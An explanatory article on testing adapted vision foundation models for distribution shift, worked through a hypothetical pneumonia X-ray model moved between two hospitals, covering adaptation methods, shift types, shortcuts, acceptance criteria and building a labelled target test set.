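# Validating vision models on new datasets and testing how far they generalise

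## Vision foundation models, how they are adapted, and how data can differ

A vision foundation model is a model that developers train once on a very large, general collection of images and others then adapt to their own tasks. A hospital may adapt one to chest X-rays, while a factory adapts the same model to photographs of machine parts. Validating the adapted model means checking whether it does what its users want on their own images. Those images nearly always differ somehow from the training data, and a model that scored well in its developers' tests can do much worse on them.

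Developers might adapt a foundation model to flag pneumonia using labelled chest X-rays from one hospital, and find that it works well there. A second hospital, with different machines and patients, might then want to use it. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which introduces a software library of chest X-ray datasets and models, describes poor results as common in similar cases, where developers train a model on one small X-ray dataset and deploy it on another.

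### What an encoder produces

The core of a vision foundation model is its encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into small square patches and compute an embedding for each patch, usually along with one for the whole image. The length of an embedding depends on the model. In the widely used DINOv3 family, it ranges from 768 numbers in the "base" model to 4,096 in the largest, according to the model list in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026).

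A single number in an embedding rarely has a meaning a person could name. The useful information is in the embeddings' positions relative to each other, since training tends to place images with similar content close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Which images count as similar depends on how the developers trained the encoder, and there are two main families of training methods.

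One family of models learns from images paired with text. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space, so one can compare a picture with a sentence. Each training step computes the similarity of every image to every text in a batch of N pairs, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. With N at 32,768, the task amounts to picking the right caption for an image out of 32,768 candidates.

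Google's SigLIP keeps the paired data but changes the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) describes the new loss as a pairwise sigmoid loss. This treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together, instead of comparing pairs across the batch. Its successor, SigLIP 2, adds caption writing and two objectives from image-only training (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*).

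The other family uses no text. In DINO-style training, two copies of a network, the "student" and the "teacher", receive differently cropped and altered views of the same image. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes the mechanism for DINOv2. The teacher's output for one view determines how strongly that view belongs to each of a set of prototypes, which are cluster centres that form during training. The student learns to predict the same assignment from another view. Only the student is trained by gradient descent; the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. Under a further objective, the student learns to match the teacher's output for patches that are hidden from the student. The supervision comes from the fact that two crops of one photograph show the same thing, so the images need no labels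 or descriptions.

To train DINOv3, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta (*DINOv3*, 2025) selected a balanced set of 1,689 million images from about 17 billion public Instagram images. They added images that resembled those in selected research datasets, and included some public datasets in full. The largest model has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network), and the team compressed it into smaller models for ordinary use. During training, whole-image classification kept improving, but after roughly 200,000 steps the patch embeddings got worse at showing where things were, which matters for anyone looking for a small finding in a large image. The team addressed this with Gram anchoring, which keeps the pattern of similarities between patches close to that of an earlier version of the same model.

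SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are still the usual reference points for the two families in late 2026. *RADIO1D* (2026) treats them as two popular specialists, SigLIP 2 for connecting images to language models and DINOv3 for tasks that need an answer for each image region. Xia and Liu (2026), in *CLIP → SigLIP 2*, a university lecture from September, treat SigLIP 2 as the frontier model of its line. Clubic's *Mistral ouvre Clipstral, une IA capable de retrouver photos et vidéos* reports that the French company Mistral presented a newer image-text encoder, Clipstral, on 30 November 2026. Csákány (2026), in *Clipstral*, ranks it second on classification in a comparison with 13 other encoders with publicly available weights. In a new test from the same work, on small details in high-resolution images, every model scored within 10 points of chance when given the full image. Pneumonia can show as a small,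 faint patch, so this result is a reason for caution in radiology, although a weak score without task-specific training does not prove that the detail is missing from the embedding.

### Four ways of adapting the model

Adaptation is any step that fits a foundation model to a task or dataset. The common methods differ in how much of the model they change, from none of it to all of it.

Zero-shot classification changes nothing. The developer writes a description of each class, perhaps "a chest X-ray showing pneumonia" and "a chest X-ray with clear lungs", and the text encoder turns each into an embedding. If s₁ and s₂ are the cosine similarities of an image to the two descriptions, the probability of pneumonia is

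exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ)),

where τ is a scaling constant from training. The wording of the descriptions has a measurable effect. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." in place of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates.

In 2021, zero-shot CLIP did about as well, on average over 20 datasets, as a classifier trained on the same embeddings with four labelled examples per class. It did poorly on several specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph node tissue and classifying satellite images. Encoders have improved since, but Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, still say that foundation models often degrade on specialised images such as microscopy. Zero-shot classification also needs a text encoder.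 The DINO recipe does not produce one, and Siméoni and colleagues aligned DINOv3 with text in a separate step afterwards.

A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains a simple classifier on its embeddings. For an embedding z, the probe computes a weighted sum, w·z + b, and converts it into a probability. With 1,024 numbers in the embedding and a yes-or-no question, there are only 1,025 values to learn, so a few hundred labelled X-rays may be enough to train a useful probe. Radford and colleagues point out that a zero-shot classifier has the same linear form, but its weights come from the text encoder instead of labelled images. On most of their datasets, it scored 10 to 25 points lower than a probe trained on all the labels. The probe's performance is also limited, because it can only use what the frozen encoder already puts into the embedding.

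Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, works inside the encoder, on the weight matrices that make up most of a transformer. It freezes each chosen matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which B starts at zero so that the model initially behaves exactly like the foundation model. After training, the developer adds BA into W, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. *Automatic Rank Determination for Low-Rank Adaptation via Submodular Function Maximization* (2025) gives the reduction in trainable values for a matrix with n₁ columns and n₂ rows as n₁n₂ to r(n₁ + n₂), where r is the rank, a small number that the developer picks. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 16,384 values instead of 1,048,576. Applying it to two such matrices in each of an encoder's 24 layers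 requires training about 786,000 values.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, which gives the model more freedom to adapt to images that look nothing like web photographs. Gardès and colleagues compared full fine-tuning of DINOv3, whose encoder has 306 million weights, with a linear probe of under one million weights on the frozen model. They tested both on cell microscopy, satellite images, wildlife cameras and chest X-rays. Full fine-tuning gave inconsistent gains over the probe and did worse on the wildlife images. Fine-tuning can erase some of the foundation model's useful generality.

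The same team proposes another method for organisations with many images but few labels. They continue the DINO-style training on unlabelled images from the new field, guided by information that comes with the files (for chest X-rays, the position from which the machine took the picture), then freeze the encoder and train a probe. In their matched comparisons, this beat both full fine-tuning and the frozen encoder without the extra training. The result is encouraging for hospitals, which have many unlabelled X-rays, but it comes from the team that proposed the method.

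The choice of method affects how much there is to check afterwards. A zero-shot model has had little chance to learn the first hospital's quirks because it never trained on that hospital's images, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 306 million parameters on those images and gives the model far more opportunity to learn them.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets. Write x for an image and y for its label, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. P(x) is then how often each sort of image turns up, P(y) how common pneumonia is, P(y|x) the chance of pneumonia given the image, and P(x|y) the range of images that patients with or without pneumonia produce. The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways:

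P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a fashion dataset built to study these shifts, gives their formal definitions side by side.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Suppose the second hospital treats older patients, so more of its X-rays show pacemakers and enlarged hearts. If a given image has the same chance of showing pneumonia at either hospital, P(y|x) has not changed. The model can still fail, because it trained on few X-rays with these features and may approximate P(y|x) poorly for them.

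Many writers also count a new X-ray machine as covariate shift. *CheXstray* (2022), on monitoring medical imaging models, lists equipment updates and imaging protocols among the causes, along with patient demographics. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change in patients "population shift" and a change in how the machine records them "acquisition shift". The distinction matters because a grey haze that means fluid in the lung on one machine could be ordinary underexposure on another, in which case P(y|x) has changed too. The assumption that P(y|x) stays fixed therefore has to be justified for each case.

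Label shift is the reverse case, in which P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, but 10% of the first hospital's X-rays show it and 30% of the second's do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for any image are multiplied by the ratio of the two hospitals' base odds, (0.3/0.7) / (0.1/0.9), or about 3.9. An image that correctly received a probability of 50% at the first hospital should receive about 79% at the second. A model that keeps its old probabilities will understate the risk for every patient, even though it ranks the images as well as before. This is fairly easy to correct if the new prevalence is known, since it only requires reweighting the classes.

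Concept shift means that P(y|x) changes, so the same image should now get a different label, usually because the meaning of a label has changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a chest X-ray example: after 2020, doctors might label certain hazy patches as COVID-19 pneumonia where they would earlier have written bacterial pneumonia. If the first hospital counted COVID-19 as pneumonia and the second records it as a separate label, pneumonia predictions that were correct at the first hospital will count as false positives at the second, even on identical images. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe kind of shift. It is also the hardest to notice, because the images may look the same as before and only new labels reveal the change.

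These definitions overlap. In the prevalence example, P(y|x) rose from 50% to 79%, so the short definition would count label shift as a case of concept shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* avoids this overlap by taking the direction of causation into account. Where the disease produces the image, it uses "concept shift" only for a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same, which other papers call "conditional shift". *TorchXRayVision* uses "covariate shift" differently, to mean that a nuisance variable, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, is correlated with the disease in one dataset but not in the next. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check which definition each one uses. Hospitals also seldom differ in only one respect, and the second hospital may well have older patients, more pneumonia and different record-keeping.

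### Three bodies of data

A shift is a difference between two sets of data, and foundation models involve three. The pretraining data are the large collection the foundation model first trained on, such as the Instagram images used to train DINOv3. The source data are the labelled images developers use to adapt the model and first test it, here the first hospital's X-rays. The target data are the images the model will be used on, here the second hospital's X-rays. Zero-shot models also involve all three, but developers use the source data only for testing and perhaps for choosing the descriptions.

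Researchers call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. This is clear for a model trained from scratch on one dataset, but an adapted foundation model has both pretraining data and source data, and an image can be OOD relative to one and not the other. A new X-ray from the first hospital is in-distribution relative to the source data, but far from typical of a pretraining collection made up mostly of everyday photographs. A holiday snapshot uploaded by mistake is ordinary relative to the pretraining data but far out-of-distribution relative to the source data. An X-ray from the second hospital may be unusual relative to both, to different degrees.

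So a claim that a model "generalises out-of-distribution" has no definite meaning until its author names the reference set. Good accuracy at the second hospital would show that the model handles the shift from source to target, but not that it can handle images unlike anything in its pretraining data. Few people outside the company that built the model know what those data contain, and web collections may well include X-rays.

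The second hospital's staff first write down what the model should do, in a form they can test. They label a sample of their own X-rays to measure the model's accuracy, and estimate its accuracy on the rest. Next they look for groups of images on which the model fails, check that its answers depend on the lungs and not on a marking in the corner of the film, and compare the model with its state before adaptation. It is harder to measure how the model would behave on images unlike any in its training data. Finally, they decide whether to deploy the model, and if they do, they keep checking it.

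## Stating the intended behaviour as claims that can be tested

Developers usually test an adapted model by setting aside a random part of their labelled source images, training on the rest, and measuring the model's accuracy on the held-out part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together make this score a sound estimate of future performance: the test images are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), they are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate only covers new images from that distribution. A score of 93% at the first hospital predicts about 93% on that hospital's next X-rays. The score does not show which parts of the image the model relied on, and that can determine how well the model does at the second hospital.

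### Shortcuts

A model can give correct answers for a reason that its developers would reject. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Researchers also call the cue behind such a rule a shortcut. The cue predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the developers want the model to use.

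Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the training data: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on more held-out images with the same layout could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

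They also describe a real pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the film. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

A model can rely on such cues even when the proper evidence is sufficient, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They trained a linear classifier to separate the first five handwritten digits from the other five, using features that fully determined the answer. They also gave it one extra number, standing in for a background colour, that tended to agree with the label during training, and reversed the association at test time. The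 stronger the association had been in training, the worse the classifier did. They trace this to imbalances that the association creates in the training data. A model could therefore still use the token even if every positive X-ray showed clear signs of pneumonia.

### Underspecification

Sometimes the data force a model to use the wrong cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, sometimes using information that was not in the photograph, so a model could get the highest score only by using the ink.

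A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of these models may use the right evidence, but nothing in the procedure favours it, so which model the developers get depends on arbitrary choices.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training. The researchers also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model pretrained on a much bigger image collection, 30 times from the same starting point, varying only the seed and the way of setting initial values. They then ran two stress tests, which probe particular behaviours. ImageNet-C corrupts the ImageNet test images, for example by pixelating them or changing the contrast, and ObjectNet shows familiar kinds of object in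 unusual settings and positions.

| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet-C, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet-C, changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on the standard test. The spread in accuracy was about 20 times as large among the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images and among the BiT copies on images with changed contrast. Choosing the copy with the best standard score would not have helped much, because those scores had no clear correlation with accuracy on the corrupted images. On ObjectNet, the spread was two to five times that on the standard test. Two BiT copies disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 9% of standard images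 from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because models can disagree more often when they are less accurate.

An experiment with retinal photographs is closer to the hospital case. The same team fine-tuned a model for diabetic eye disease ten times, again changing only the random initialisation, and tested the copies on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their ability to rank diseased above healthy eyes varied more on these photographs than on the standard test, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between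 copies by more than chance would easily explain for one skin type (p = 0.03), but not for the others the team examined, and the team calls these results exploratory.

All these models date from 2020 or earlier, and the size of the effect may well differ in current encoders. But the BiT and retinal experiments, like most uses of a foundation model, start from one pretrained model that can be adapted in many ways. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method. If the first hospital's developers retrain their model with a new seed, the second hospital needs to repeat its tests, even if the held-out score has not changed.

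### Four kinds of claim

"The model should recognise pneumonia" is too vague to test. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a broad concept from its explicit definition, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine learning practitioners tend to go straight from the concept to the instrument. Their paper is about generative AI, but the definition is just as easy to skip with X-rays. Someone has to decide whether COVID-19 counts as pneumonia, and whether to base the diagnosis on a radiologist's reading or a laboratory result.

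D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a stress test could prove false. For an image classifier, four kinds of claim cover most of what users want: performance on the target data, minimum performance on named slices, invariance and dependence. Each claim needs a measure, a threshold and conditions of use.

The two hospitals' pneumonia model can serve as an example, though the case and its figures are invented. The developers adapted the model with LoRA, and on held-out X-rays from the first hospital it flagged 93% of those with pneumonia and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. The second hospital wants to use the flags in its emergency department to decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first. A radiologist still reads every X-ray, so a patient whose pneumonia the model misses waits in the ordinary queue, and a false alarm makes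 other patients wait longer. As in the earlier example of label shift, 10% of the first hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 30% of the second's.

**Performance on the target data.** Plain accuracy is a poor measure here, because a model that never flags anything would be right 70% of the time. The hospital uses sensitivity, the share of X-rays with pneumonia that the model flags, and specificity, the share of X-rays without pneumonia that it leaves unflagged. Suppose it requires 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Among 1,000 X-rays, a model that just meets both thresholds flags 270 of the 300 with pneumonia and 105 of the 700 without, so 72% of its flags are correct. At the first hospital's rate of pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 40% of flags correct. Radiologists can judge whether this performance is good enough to work with if they know which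 patients the figures describe.

**Minimum performance for named slices.** A slice is a group of images that share a describable property, and a good overall average can hide poor performance on one slice. If 20% of the pneumonia X-rays come from portable machines and the model catches 70% of those and 95% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is exactly 90%. The hospital therefore names the slices it cares about in advance and sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each. It includes specificity because a model could reach any sensitivity on portable X-rays by flagging all of them.

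**Invariance.** Some changes to an image should not change the model's answer. If the hospital processes an X-ray to look as though it came from another of its machines, or removes the marker in the corner, the flag should stay the same. In *Vision Checklist*, Du, Legastelois and colleagues (2022) write such claims as templates with explicit percentages: after rotating p% of an image's patches, q% of the altered images should keep their label. These claims hold only if the change preserves the right answer. If a machine produces images so dark that radiologists can no longer see the pneumonia, the model is not at fault for changing its answer. A model that never flags anything passes every invariance test, so invariance means little by itself.

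**Dependence.** Other changes should alter the answer. An X-ray with the lungs removed contains no evidence of pneumonia, so a model that still flags it must be using something else. Du and colleagues combine dependence with invariance in a single hypothesis, which they illustrate with a chest X-ray model: altering the regions that contribute most to a prediction should usually change the label, and altering the others should rarely do so. However, they find these regions with a method that estimates what the model used, so their hypothesis can hold even for a model that relies entirely on a metal token. The hospital needs to choose the region from anatomy instead. It also needs to remove the lungs carefully, because a crude black patch might change the answer just by making the image look strange.

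The hospital's staff write these claims as acceptance criteria, which are measurable conditions. They set the criteria before testing so that nobody can adjust a threshold to fit the score.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the target data | Sensitivity and specificity against radiologists' agreed readings | At least 90% and 85% | Adult emergency patients, frontal X-rays, the hospital's current machines |
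| Floor for named slices | The same two measures in each slice | At least 85% and 75% | Portable machines, fixed machines, patients over 75 |
| Invariance | Share of X-rays whose flag changes with a simulated change of machine or without the corner marker | At most 3% | Changes that leave the radiologists' reading the same |
| Dependence | Share of correct flags that disappear without the lungs | At least 90% | X-rays with pneumonia that the model flagged |

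The thresholds depend on what is at stake. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that all stakeholders first state how much remaining risk they would accept, and that the standard of evidence rise with the possible harm. If the hospital wanted the model to clear patients without a radiologist, a sensitivity of 90% would leave one in ten pneumonia cases unread, so the table would need much stricter thresholds. As part of the decision to deploy, the staff must also settle how certain an estimate has to be to count as a pass.

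### What a passed test supports

Salaudeen and colleagues treat validity as a property of a claim, judged by the evidence for it, rather than a property of a test. The same score can support one claim but not another. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which one cannot. Sensitivity on adult emergency X-rays is a criterion, so the hospital mainly has to ask whether the sample covers the relevant cases (content validity) and whether the result holds where the model will be used (external validity). "Understands chest X-rays" is a claim about a construct. Supporting it would take evidence that the test captures understanding rather than a narrower skill, and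 that the score agrees with other measures of understanding. Salaudeen and colleagues accept ImageNet as a test of how well models learn to predict its labels, but warn against taking a high score as a sign of comprehensive visual understanding.

Freiesleben and Zezulka reach a similar conclusion about ImageNet. They cite a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original recipe. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Later researchers found the same pattern with other image collections. A published score is thus a fair guide to which of two models is better, but a poor guide to how often either will be right on new data. The second hospital therefore can't use a ranking to determine whether the model will catch 90% of pneumonias.

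Freiesleben and Zezulka add separate conditions for decisions based on scores. The decision rule must reflect what is useful, be fair across subgroups and have no harmful effects on the wider system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system had high sensitivity and specificity on past images, but showing that it works in a clinic requires evidence from the clinic. The second hospital could likewise meet all four criteria and still find that patients with pneumonia get treatment no sooner, perhaps because the radiologists were never causing the delay.

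However, no list of claims can be complete. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why developers train models on examples. Salaudeen and colleagues agree that no checklist settles every question of validity. In experiments on underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues often found little correlation between results on different stress tests, so a model that passes the scanner test may still fail after a change that nobody listed, such as a new way of compressing the images.

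This objection rules out any general claim that a model which passes is reliable, but not the narrower claims. The last step of Freiesleben and Zezulka's procedure is to restrict the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The hospital does this through its conditions of use, which exclude children's X-rays because it has no evidence about them. When staff discover a new kind of failure, they can add a claim to the table and test again. The invariance and dependence criteria could still miss a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because they only cover changes that someone chose to test. Measuring performance on a representative sample of the target data does not require anyone to foresee the shortcut, because errors are counted whatever their cause.

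## Building a labelled test set from the target data

The second hospital has to label X-rays of its own because even a high score at the first hospital may not carry over. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, measured how much scores can differ between datasets of white blood cell images. They trained a linear probe on each of 15 frozen encoders to sort the cells into five types. They used 70% of the 10,298 images in one dataset, Acevedo, for training and held out the other 30% for testing. They then tested the same probes on three other datasets, whose makers had used different microscopes and ways of preparing the blood.

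The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each cell type, with every type weighted equally. F1 for one type is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's predictions of that type that are correct and R is the share of cells of that type that the model labels correctly. A model that misses a rare type therefore gets a low score even if its overall accuracy is high. *WBCBench 2026* (2026), a blood-cell classification competition, ranks entries by macro-F1 for this reason.

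| Encoder | Specialism | Acevedo, held-out | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Red blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | None | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| CLIP-B/16 | None | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

All 15 encoders scored between 0.980 and 0.997 on Acevedo. Sharma and Tapadiva report drops of 34% to 72% on the other datasets, although the individual scores they list give drops of 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L, the best encoder on Acevedo, came 10th of 15 on MLL23, even though its pretraining data included that dataset. Part of its fall came from testing it on images smaller than its default size. At the default size it did better, but still worse than the smaller model, DinoBloom-S. When each of the four datasets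 was used in turn as the source, the best encoder on the source was not the best on the target in 8 of the 12 source-target pairs.

This seems to contradict the finding that models kept their ranking on a rebuilt ImageNet test, but the blood-cell encoders were within 0.017 of each other on Acevedo, so tiny differences determined their order there. The new ImageNet images were also collected using the original procedure, while the blood-cell datasets came from different equipment. A source ranking is probably most useful when the source test separates the models clearly and the shift is mild.

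The probes' confidence was also unreliable outside Acevedo. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on Acevedo but about 35 on the other datasets, where the probes were mostly overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. Fitting the constant on Acevedo reduced the gap only to about 31 points. Fitting it on 32 labelled images from the new dataset reduced the gap to about 9, close to the 7 achieved using every label. A few dozen target labels can therefore correct much of a model's miscalibration, although temperature scaling doesn't change which class the model predicts.

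The audit's datasets lacked consistent patient identifiers, so cells from one patient could be in both the training and the held-out parts of Acevedo. This may have made the near-perfect scores somewhat too high. The laboratories may also have labelled borderline cells differently, in which case the model's errors would account for only part of the drop.

### Why altered source images are not enough

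Developers without target data can try to make their own test harder. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, did this for twelve foundation models that specialise in microscope images of tissue, along with older ResNet models. In ordinary cross-validation, the developer splits the data randomly into five parts, or folds, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has served as the test. Their non-redundant version, NR-Kfold, replaces the random split in three steps:

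1. An encoder computes an embedding for every image.
2. Within each class, a clustering algorithm sorts the embeddings into five groups of similar images.
3. Each group goes as a whole into one fold, so the test images look unlike the training images of the same class.

Yajnik and colleagues measured the change in AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The average loss from the harder split ranged from 0.02 on one dataset to 0.23 on PanNuke. They link the larger loss to images from the same patients and slides appearing in more than one of PanNuke's splits. A random split of such data makes a model look better than it is, so some of the 0.23 probably reflects an inflated starting score. The strongest models lost about 0.07 on average, while some weaker ones lost up to 0.36.

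NR-Kfold needs no new labels, and a large drop in performance is a useful warning. But it only rearranges images the developers already have, so it cannot include the effect of a machine that produced none of them. Yajnik and colleagues offer it as an approximation to deployment at another site, but they do not compare the drop with one measured at a real new site.

Simulated changes have a similar weakness. When Sharma and Tapadiva altered the colours of cell images to imitate other stains, the changes had little effect on DinoBloom, yet it did badly on real images from MLL23. The real difference between laboratories was easy to detect in the embeddings, from which a linear classifier could identify which of the four datasets a cell came from with 99.7% accuracy on average, compared with 89.1% for the type of cell.

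### Collecting the images

The test set contains the kind of X-ray specified by the conditions of use in the acceptance criteria, which is a frontal X-ray of an adult emergency patient, taken on one of the hospital's current machines. The staff list all such X-rays from the past year and draw from the list at random. They use a full year because pneumonia is seasonal. They keep blurred and badly positioned X-rays because the model will receive those too. A teaching collection would contain too many textbook cases, although it would be quicker to assemble.

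Random sampling also preserves the mix of classes, which matters because a correction that helps on a balanced test set can do harm on the real mix. Sharma and Tapadiva tried to correct for the new microscopes by rescaling each target dataset's embeddings to a common average and spread. This improved macro-F1 when there were equal numbers of each cell type, but lowered it by 0.07 when the mix was like that of normal blood, with 62% of the cells of one type.

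A random sample may contain too few X-rays from an important group, such as those taken on portable machines. The staff can label extra X-rays from that group, as long as they weight each group by its real share of the target data when they compute the overall figure.

**Patients and sites.** The hospital will need some labelled X-rays for tuning, for instance to set the score above which the model flags an X-ray. All of a patient's X-rays must go into either the tuning set or the test set, because X-rays of the same chest show the same scars, shape and implants. The staff also leave out patients who appear in the first hospital's adaptation data, perhaps because they transferred from there. Developers who want a model for many hospitals need to hold out whole hospitals, preferably several. In the blood-cell audit, RedDino scored 0.45, 0.54 and 0.70 on the three new datasets, so developers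 could not have predicted the others well from any one of these scores.

Test images that are copies of adaptation images can inflate the measured accuracy, because the model may have memorised their labels. The same X-ray can exist in several versions, with a different crop, contrast or file format, and under different patient numbers. Suppose that 20% of the test images are copies, and that the model gets all of these right and 88% of the rest. Its measured accuracy is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 88% = 90.4%, which hides that it falls short of 90% on new images. Comparing file checksums finds exact copies. To find the others, the staff can compute the embeddings of all the images, find the most similar adaptation image for each test image, and look at the closest pairs. They have to look because chest X-rays resemble each other so much that a high cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of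 a copy. The foundation model's pretraining data may also contain copies of test images, but the hospital usually can't check this.

**A locked test set.** Every decision based on test scores makes those scores less trustworthy. Suppose that developers test 20 versions of a model on 300 images, and that all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. Each score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 93% on average. Similar models usually share some errors, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. The hospital therefore makes all its choices on the tuning set, including the choice between models and any temperature scaling, and scores the final model once on the locked set. If the model fails and the developers revise it, the next test needs new images.

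### Checking the labels

Even a low rate of labelling errors can distort the result substantially. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and the model exactly meets the hospital's thresholds of 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity. One radiologist labels all the X-rays, missing 5% of the pneumonias and wrongly reporting pneumonia in 5% of the other X-rays. The radiologist then labels 320 X-rays as pneumonia, but only 285 of them show it. If the model's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's, the model flags about 262 of the 320. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 82%, and it fails the test even though its true sensitivity meets the threshold.

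The distortion can also favour the model. If the first hospital's radiologists tend to overlook a faint pattern, a model adapted on their labels may learn to overlook it too. If the radiologists who label the test set have the same habit, the model's misses would match their labels and be scored as correct. Test labels also favour the model if the readers can see its flag and let it influence them.

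The hospital therefore has two radiologists read every X-ray without seeing the flag or each other's reading, and a third settles disagreements. The rate of agreement shows how clear the task is, but some agreement happens by chance. If each reader reports pneumonia in 30% of the X-rays, they would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above that level by the maximum possible agreement above it. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.76. If agreement is much lower on one group of X-rays, the definition of pneumonia may need more detail for that group.

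It is cheaper to have a second reader check only the X-rays on which the first reader and the model disagree. This corrects the label errors that make the model look worse but leaves those that make it look better. In the example above, with a second reader who is always right, this method gives a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 85.7%, both slightly too high. The bias is small here only because the model and the first reader make unrelated mistakes. Rereading a random sample of the X-rays on which they agree would show whether they share more errors than they would by chance.

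### How many images

For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 90% accuracy, 865 images give an interval of plus or minus 2 percentage points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

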